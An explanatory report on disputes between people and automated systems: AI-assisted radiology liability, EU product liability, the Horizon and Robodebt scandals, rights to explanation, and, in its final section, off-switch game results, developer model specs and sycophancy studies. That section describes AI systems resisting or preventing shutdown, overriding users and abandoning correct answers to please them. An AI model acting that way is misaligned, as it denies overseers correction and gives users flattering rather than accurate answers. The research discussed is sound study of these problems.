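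In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist used AI affected how many people sided with the patient. They told 282 people about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan although the AI system had correctly flagged it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag already visible, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

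The second radiologist was wrong twice, but participants may have thought that two readings showed more care. Since Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that reading first improves diagnosis, a hospital that required two readings might lose fewer lawsuits without preventing more injuries. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the system has also missed the abnormality.

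All of these participants read short summaries and did not hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors. The experiments are therefore better evidence that disagreeing with an AI system can count against a doctor than of how often the doctor would lose a malpractice case.

### The hospital

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. This gives the patient someone with more money to sue, but he must still prove that the doctor was negligent. (In the United States, many hospital doctors are not employees, which complicates the claim.)

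He can also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for example by installing the system without testing it on local patients, ignoring reports of missed tumours or giving doctors too little time for each scan. He then has to prove that a reasonable hospital would have acted differently and that this would have prevented his injury.

The last step can be very difficult. Suppose the hospital's setting catches 18 of 20 tumours, and proper testing would have led the hospital to choose a setting that catches the same 18 and one more. Only one of the two patients whose tumours the system missed would have benefited. If nobody can tell which, each has a 50% chance of being that patient, so neither can show that better testing would *probably* have helped him.

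The case for making the hospital pay is that it has more control than the doctor. It chooses the system, the threshold and the staffing, and it can record which patients the system misdiagnoses. If it had to pay for injuries from both wrongly following the system and wrongly overruling it, it would have a reason to reduce the total.

The main argument against making hospitals liable for an AI system's errors is that a badly designed rule could discourage them from using a system that is more accurate than their doctors. If a hospital had to pay for every error the system made, but only for its doctors' careless errors, it might save money by continuing to rely on the less accurate doctors. A hospital also can't correct a fault in software that another company controls.

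In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, so these claims still depend largely on national law. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems a way to obtain evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue liability insurers directly.

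### The producer

The patient may not have to show that anyone was careless if he sues the company that made the system. Under EU product liability law, he has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes product liability claims more useful for people harmed by AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product however the company supplies it, including through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. While the software is under its control, the manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to provide necessary safety updates. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

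The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure, and Cutajar (2026) says in *Defective By Design* that this has long obstructed claims. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

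But a wrong output isn't necessarily a defect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A system that catches 18 of 20 tumours, and whose manufacturer says so, might pass this test. The patient would have a stronger case if an update had made the system miss many more. If no one was careless and the system was not defective, the patient may get nothing from the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer.

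The strongest argument for making the manufacturer pay is that it can correct a fault once and protect patients in every hospital that uses the system. The patient also doesn't have to find out which of the manufacturer's engineers or suppliers was careless. But the manufacturer has limited control over how hospitals use the system. It could also protect itself by making the system flag nearly everything, since a missed tumour is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

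The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after" that date, but a correction moved the cut-off a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).) Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will overlap for about ten years. A patient harmed next year by a system his hospital installed in 2025 may therefore have to rely on the old rules.

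Member states had until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and many prepared late. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve states had draft laws. Seven had taken only initial steps, and the other five had shown no public progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. The law lets courts order disclosure of evidence from suppliers and other third parties too, though these parties can protect their trade secrets. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

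These delays matter because a directive doesn't normally give one private party a direct claim against another. A patient in a state that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national rules, although the courts there should interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

The states that have acted or published drafts also differ, for example on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Manufacturers normally have this defence. Germany keeps it for most products, but Finland plans to go on excluding it. The difference could decide a case about a learning system whose fault nobody knew how to detect.

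### Software that a doctor is supposed to check

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including much medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the manufacturer must intend the software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images, such as scans, isn't exempt and is still regulated as a device. A program that recommends treatments based on a patient's written record might be exempt.

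In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to help with this review by explaining the software's inputs, its logic and the evidence behind it. That is useful, but it doesn't ensure that doctors do the review. The statutory condition is that the manufacturer intends the software to make the review possible, and a doctor with a few minutes for each patient may just accept the recommendation. If the software uses an opaque model, she may be able to check the sources it cites but not how it weighed them.

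Giving people the means to review a recommendation independently may not be enough to make them do so. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists checked scans for aneurysms, weak spots where an artery bulges. A false AI finding made them more likely to believe that an aneurysm was there, even though they could see the images themselves. Inexperienced radiologists also recommended more follow-up examinations, while very experienced ones largely resisted the error. This software would not qualify for the exemption, so the study is only indirect evidence about software that does.

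The exemption doesn't protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. But the manufacturer can argue that the doctor had the means to catch the error, which is a good argument only if she had the time and knowledge to use them.

### When deferring is legally safer

The earlier rule was that a doctor should overrule a 90% reliable system only if her own calibrated confidence is above 90%. That rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Now suppose that she thinks only about her legal risk. Let *p* be her chance of losing a lawsuit if she wrongly follows the system, *q* her chance if she wrongly overrules it, and *c* her confidence. Overruling is legally safer when

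*c* × 0.1 × *p* > (1 − *c*) × 0.9 × *q*.

If *p* and *q* are equal, she still needs to be more than 90% sure. She needs to be more than 93% sure if *q* is one and a half times *p*, and more than 96% sure if *q* is three times *p*. The ratio in Bernstein's brain case was roughly one and a half, since about 75% sided with the patient if the system had found the bleed and 50% if it had missed it. The comparison is loose, because the radiologist in the second version agreed with the system and didn't defer to it.

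The doctor who was 95% sure in half of her cases would therefore keep overruling the system in the first two situations but stop in the third. If courts punished only departures from the system's advice, *p* would be zero, and overruling would be legally safer only if she was certain.

Over 2,000 cases, a clinician who overruled an AI system whenever she disagreed with it and was 95% sure would be wrong 150 times. In 45 of those cases she would have rejected a correct output, so she could be liable. If she always deferred, she would be wrong 200 times and liable for none of them. Deferring would spare her 45 possible lawsuits but give 50 more patients the wrong answer. The 95 patients who got the right answer because she overruled the system would probably never know, and no jury would hear their cases.

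In practice, a doctor's legal risk also depends on which mistake she might make. If the system flags a scan that she thinks is normal, she can protect herself by ordering another test, because patients seldom have a claim worth bringing over an unnecessary test. If the system classifies a scan as normal but she suspects a tumour, ordering the test is again safer, even though it means overruling the system. Fear of liability therefore favours testing, and it favours deference mainly when the system flags a scan.

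This could lead to many unnecessary tests. The system described in the aneurysm study catches 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people, in a group where 2% have an aneurysm. Of every 100 scans, about 16 would produce a false alarm and fewer than 2 would correctly flag an aneurysm. A radiologist who followed every flag to avoid a lawsuit would recommend follow-up for about nine healthy people for each person with an aneurysm.

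Courts could reduce this pressure by letting jurors hear how often a system's flags are wrong. They could also apply the same test to a doctor who followed a wrong output and one who rejected a correct output, by asking whether the doctor had adequate reasons for the decision at the time.

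## When the person affected disputes the system

A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system can overrule it, but someone whose loan, benefits or job depends on an institution's system usually has to persuade the institution that the system is wrong. She may lose even when she is right if she has to prove the mistake and only the institution can see how the system works.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

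In Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, courts for years trusted accounting software over the word of hundreds of people who were telling the truth. Horizon followed rules programmers had written and was not AI, but the case shows how badly disputes between people and a system can go.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract, often alongside a shop. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, Horizon reported a shortfall, which the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to repay.

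Some of these shortfalls never existed. In 2015 a user in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer to a second branch. The screen froze, she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. According to Horizon, the second branch should have had £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

Sub-postmasters said they had taken nothing and could not explain the figures. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, has described how a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge. Arbuthnot (2026), in *CW@60*, remembers Hamilton, then his constituent, as "the most believable person in the world".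 Many others recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had this problem. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900.

### How the burden fell on the defendants

The law on computer evidence changed just as Horizon arrived. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer's document to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing the section. BCS's *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (2024) lists the Commission's reasons, which included that the section missed the major causes of inaccuracy and that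 new technology made it harder to comply with.

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

It was unfair to expect sub-postmasters to show that Horizon was at fault, because they had little means of doing so. The barrister Paul Marshall argues, as Computer Weekly reports, that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. Fujitsu held the error records, and a defendant could hardly know what to ask for without having seen them.

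The presumption also draws attention to how often the software is right overall, when the relevant figure is how many of the shortfalls it reports are real. Suppose, with invented figures, that branches submit 100,000 monthly accounts. The software creates a false shortfall in 50 of them and correctly reports a shortfall in another 50, where the sub-postmaster has stolen money. The software is right 99.95% of the time, yet half the shortfalls are false. A sub-postmaster's request for an investigation is also evidence, because a thief has little reason to ask for one. If 40 of the 50 innocent sub-postmasters ring the helpline and only 10 of the 50 thieves do, four out of five callers are innocent.

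The wrongful convictions had other causes besides the presumption. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. The Post Office was usually the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once, and it failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. According to Legal Cheek, the ministry has cautioned that new evidence rules would not cure a deliberate failure to disclose. Section 69 did not guarantee protection either. The Post Office was already prosecuting sub-postmasters in the 1990s, while the section was in force, over shortfalls in an earlier program called Capture. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's account of Capture, which ran from floppy disks and was also faulty. In 2026 the Post Office was still opposing the first Capture appeal.

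### How the sub-postmasters proved it

No sub-postmaster could have proved alone that Horizon was faulty. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published seven sub-postmasters' stories in 2009 and that others then formed an action group. Once people in unconnected branches were describing similar shortfalls, individual dishonesty became a much less plausible explanation.

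A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them. The claimants obtained thousands of Fujitsu's internal error records, and experts for both sides examined them. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

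In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. It said the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss, and had in effect left the accused to prove there was no loss. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

### Reforming the presumption

Despite all this, the presumption remains in force. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it between January and April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses, but the consultation page still showed no outcome in early September 2026. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. She withdrew that amendment and, on 10 March, another that would have abolished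 the presumption. In the March debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister would use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He thought this might be right, but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

The best argument for the presumption is that courts would slow down without it. Computer evidence appears in huge numbers of routine cases, such as driving offences, and the prosecution would have to prove each time that every machine worked. Chakrabarti's March amendment would largely have avoided this problem. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if no challenge would be reasonable, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Only contested cases would have taken more work. Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules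 and their criminal courts still function.

Baroness Kidron asked how someone could dispute a system's output without proper access to the system. A sensible rule would require the defendant only to give a specific reason for doubt, such as a shortfall that doubled during a helpline call. The prosecution would then have to produce the error logs, which it can get far more easily than the defendant can.

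"Was the computer working?" is a poor question for AI systems. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching system can run exactly as intended and still pick out the wrong person. A court needs to know how often such matches are wrong, especially for people like the defendant. A proposed US rule, Rule 707, comes closer to addressing this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) says the rule covers machine output that would have to meet the standard for expert evidence if a human expert offered it. According to National Law Review, the party using the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The committee reviewed the proposal in May 2026.

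AI may also affect which documents a defendant gets to see. In July 2026, the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced plans for police to use AI to review and summarise evidence. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that a useful document may look innocuous until someone understands the whole case, and that prosecutors may not know why the software marked it irrelevant. A defendant could then be disputing one system's output using evidence that another system selected.

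### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which operated between 2015 and 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than AI to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

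Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials investigated discrepancies in welfare recipients' reported income themselves. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy, which might mean finding payslips from years before. If she couldn't, the department could spread her annual income evenly across the year, treat the average as what she had earned each fortnight, and demand repayment. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato. It later agreed to refund or cancel debts worth more than A$1.7 billion.

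The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. He denies this. The commission also criticised senior officials for failing to act on legal doubts and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for further investigation. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. People were held to account only after a commission with the power to demand documents and testimony had investigated.

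### Is disbelief caused by a score an injustice?

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when a hearer gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. For example, a police officer might doubt a witness because the witness is black. Fricker doesn't count every case of undeserved disbelief, because a hearer who has misleading evidence through no fault of his own may be making an innocent mistake.

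In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), Giorgia Pozzi discusses software that US doctors and pharmacists use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. She argues that doctors may trust the score over the patient without good reason, and that this can be testimonial injustice. In 2021, *Wired* reported that doctors wouldn't treat a woman with severe pain from endometriosis because she had a high score. Her score was probably high because vets had prescribed medication for her dogs and the records listed it under her name.

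This does not fit Fricker's definition easily. The software has no attitude towards the patient, and a doctor may believe that a high score is accurate without being prejudiced. If he has no reason to suspect an error, he seems to have made an innocent mistake, although his patient suffers just as much.

The case changes once she tells him about the dogs, because he now has a specific explanation that he could check with one phone call. If he refuses to make it because he thinks people who ask for opioids always make up stories, he disbelieves her out of prejudice, and the score has given him an excuse. The designers could also be at fault if they treated ordinary consequences of serious illness, such as seeing several doctors, as signs of misuse. So Pozzi seems right that a score can contribute to testimonial injustice, but the score alone doesn't show that an injustice occurred.

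Horizon is harder to classify. Racial prejudice may have mattered in some cases, since a Post Office document that came to light in 2023 used offensive racial terms to classify suspects, but the Post Office disbelieved white sub-postmasters too. A better explanation may be that it trusted the computer too much. The philosopher José Medina argues that credibility is partly comparative, so giving one party too much can wrong another. This fits Horizon, where accepting the computer's figure meant treating the sub-postmaster as careless or dishonest. The remedy would also be different, because training staff to recognise their prejudices would have done little for Hamilton if they still assumed that Horizon couldn't be wrong.

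### Rights to a person and to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented or the law authorises it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

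The word "solely" leaves a loophole. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee rejects a loan because of it, each can say that it did not make an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that only the lender decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no useful answer from either, since the lender often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The court did not specify how strongly the lender must draw on the score for this to apply.

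In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people can demand for an automated decision (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said that a complicated formula isn't an adequate explanation. The company that assessed her credit must explain in terms she can understand how it used her data, and might do this by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

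Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not give them a right to have the decision reversed, and they probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules it depends on.

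How much an explanation helps depends on the kind of error. Many Robodebt recipients would have seen the mistake at once if someone had told them that the department had averaged their income. A Horizon user could have understood the accounting rules and still not known that the system had recorded her transfer four times while the screen was frozen.

### California's law on dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output, and the employer can't use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily", so lawyers will probably argue about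 its meaning, as they do with "draws strongly".

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. If her file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer may not use the report to dismiss her. An employer that relied primarily on the software must also tell the employee so, name someone she can contact, and, if she asks, describe the data it used about her.

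The law is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom objected that the vetoed bill would require businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The new law leaves out gig workers, whose work an app often assigns and monitors. The state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce it, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

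### What a reviewer needs

The Californian reviewer may corroborate the output with either the data that produced it or other relevant information, so a reviewer could rely on that data alone. Someone who checked the shortfall at the second branch near Dalmellington using only Horizon's printouts would have found the same missing £24,000. To find the error, she would have needed the sub-postmaster's account, the first branch's cash records and the error log. A reviewer should therefore have at least some evidence that doesn't come from the system, and should hear from the person who disputes it.

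Reviewers also need time. At one stage Robodebt generated about 20,000 letters a week. If half the recipients had challenged the result and each review had taken two hours, the department would have needed about 570 people reviewing challenges for 35 hours a week. An institution that can't staff that many reviews should send fewer letters, or check the system's method before it sends any.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to reverse the decision. EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions say that human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. A helpline worker who can only read out the shortfall and arrange repayment doesn't meet that standard. A manager who can formally reinstate an employee, but has to justify every reversal to a superior and never a dismissal, doesn't meet it either.

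Even reviewers with all this may follow the system, as many judges and radiologists tend to. An institution can test for this by secretly adding cases it knows the system got wrong. If reviewers reverse 45 of 50, a person with a genuine complaint has a good chance of being heard. If they reverse only five, she should be able to take her case to someone else, and a court should give the reviewers' approval very little weight.

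## What AI systems do when their users disagree with them

Someone who disputes a chatbot's answer can tell the chatbot directly that it is wrong, whereas someone who disputes a bank's credit decision has to persuade a reviewer. The chatbot can then keep its answer or change it. If the dispute is about what to do, it can also comply while stating its disagreement, or refuse. Computer scientists have used simple mathematical models to work out when a system should give way, and developers have written rules for when it should do so.

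### When should a system let a person stop it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is about to act and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Its only goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

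Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and a shutdown is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for her decision, and she always knows whether the action is good, she allows it only when it is good, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should therefore wait, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

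People make mistakes, of course. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, and 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot estimates that the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait whenever the human's error rate is lower than its own. The earlier rule for a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system is the same comparison from the doctor's side. The table shows average results with a human who errs in 10% of cases.

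| Probability that the action is good | Robot acts at once | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by waiting, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should build systems that are uncertain about how good their actions are. But the uncertainty also has to be accurate. If the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but it is actually good only 60% of the time, the robot will act at once and get an average payoff of 2, when waiting would have given it 5.

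A person may also be better at stopping bad actions than at allowing good ones, or the reverse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. In the example, a nervous human who stops half the good actions but never allows a bad one still averages 3. A human who approves everything without looking averages 2, the same as the robot would get with no off switch.

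The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a robot serving a perfectly rational human should sometimes prevent a shutdown. For instance, the robot might be about to delete what she thinks is the only copy of a file, when it has seen a second copy elsewhere. The obvious remedy is for the robot to tell her about the second copy. In practice, this is also much safer than preventing the shutdown, because a robot that was wrong about the second copy would have the same reason to stop her from intervening.

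### When should it disobey?

Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue against blind obedience. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual by accident. A blindly obedient robot can do no better than the orders it gets, while one that learns from a person's past orders can sometimes tell that the latest order is a mistake.

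Suppose a self-driving car's passenger is equally likely to prefer quiet roads or fast ones, and each of her orders matches her preference 80% of the time. If she first asks for a quiet road, the odds are 4 to 1 that she prefers quiet roads, so the car should obey. If she asks for quiet roads four times and then for a fast one, the odds that she prefers quiet roads are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4). The last order is probably a mistake, and the car would do better on average to ignore it.

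But she may be late for a flight, and if the car's model of her leaves out urgency, it will treat a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys too often when its model leaves out something the person cares about. A robot whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend more complex models, which make robots err on the side of obedience. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to a person's first order. A robot with a good model should nearly always obey that order, so if it calculates that it should disobey, its model has probably left something out and it should become more obedient.

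Both results assume that the robot has no goals except the human's and has a fair estimate of how often she errs. Neither assumption is safe for today's language models. Developers can't yet verify what goals a model has, and a chatbot usually has very little information about its user.

### Giving way on a decision and giving up a claim

These models are about actions, and a dispute about a fact is different. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 22:10, and she insists that it leaves at 22:40. She decides when to set out, so the chatbot can help her book a taxi for 22:20 while warning her that she will probably miss the train. But she has no authority over the timetable, and if the chatbot changes its answer to 22:40 just because she objected, she will be less informed when she makes that decision.

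When a traveller disputes a departure time given by a chatbot, her objection may be evidence that the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 960 right. Users object to 32 of the 40 wrong answers and to 48 of the right ones. Then 32 of the 80 objections, or 40%, are correct, compared with an error rate of 4% across all answers. The chatbot should therefore check the timetable again, although its first answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection would not change the probability that an answer was wrong. If the traveller says "I'm looking at the departure board", the chatbot has a good reason to reconsider, but repeating "that's wrong" more angrily adds very little evidence.

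### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's counterpart, which it also uses in training, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

The two documents give much the same guidance on ordinary decisions. The model should raise its concern and then leave the choice to the user. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility but must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under the constitution, Claude should point out when a plan seems mistaken but respect the final decision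 of the person it is working for. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy.

Sometimes a user's own instructions conflict. In a case Mowshowitz discusses, a user has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with him before ordering, but go ahead if he says he wants the cake despite the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make such instructions harder for themselves to override. He has a point, since the user presumably gave the first instruction because he expected to be tempted later.

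Neither OpenAI's guidelines nor Claude's constitution allows a model to change the facts to please a user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask an OpenAI model to take a particular perspective, but the model must not adopt one because it guesses they would like it. For example, a user who once described herself as a committed Democrat should get the same balanced account of a Supreme Court decision as anyone else. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that an earlier revision of the guidelines, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The constitution tells Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

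The two companies differ more on when a model should refuse. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own "root" rules come first and hold in every conversation. Developers' instructions come next, then users'. A model should therefore refuse a request that conflicts with a root rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants models to follow this ranking instead of acting on their own view of what is good. Anthropic's constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it leaves more to Claude's judgment. Claude may decline a task it judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would, even if Anthropic requests it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as mostly broad standards, with few clear-cut rules.

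A model that uses its own judgment can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for, but it is also more likely to override its user. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that several people he knows prefer OpenAI's approach because they worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions might have less reason to subvert that control.

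Anthropic limits how Claude may act on its disagreement. Claude may object, propose something else or openly refuse, but it may not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist a shutdown. OpenAI's current rules likewise require a model to support correction and shutdown and to flag any disagreement with a decision. These limits are sensible while nobody can check how good a model's judgment is. A user can usually get help elsewhere if a model wrongly refuses a request, but people may no longer be able to correct a model that wrongly resists a shutdown.

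These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Why models agree too easily

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users even when doing so makes an answer less accurate. It arises partly because developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained this way sometimes give agreeable answers instead of accurate ones, partly because of the human judgments used in training. If the traveller prefers the answer that says 22:40, training on her preference will push the model towards telling people what they already believe.

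A written rule against sycophancy doesn't prevent it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged such behaviour. According to *SpecEval* (2025), which examines gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour, OpenAI said one cause was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

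In 2024, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?" after they answered a question. The models reversed themselves about 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average because they abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found in 2025 that models can also be too confident in their first answer when nobody objects, and then overreact when somebody does.

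### Fourteen models under challenge

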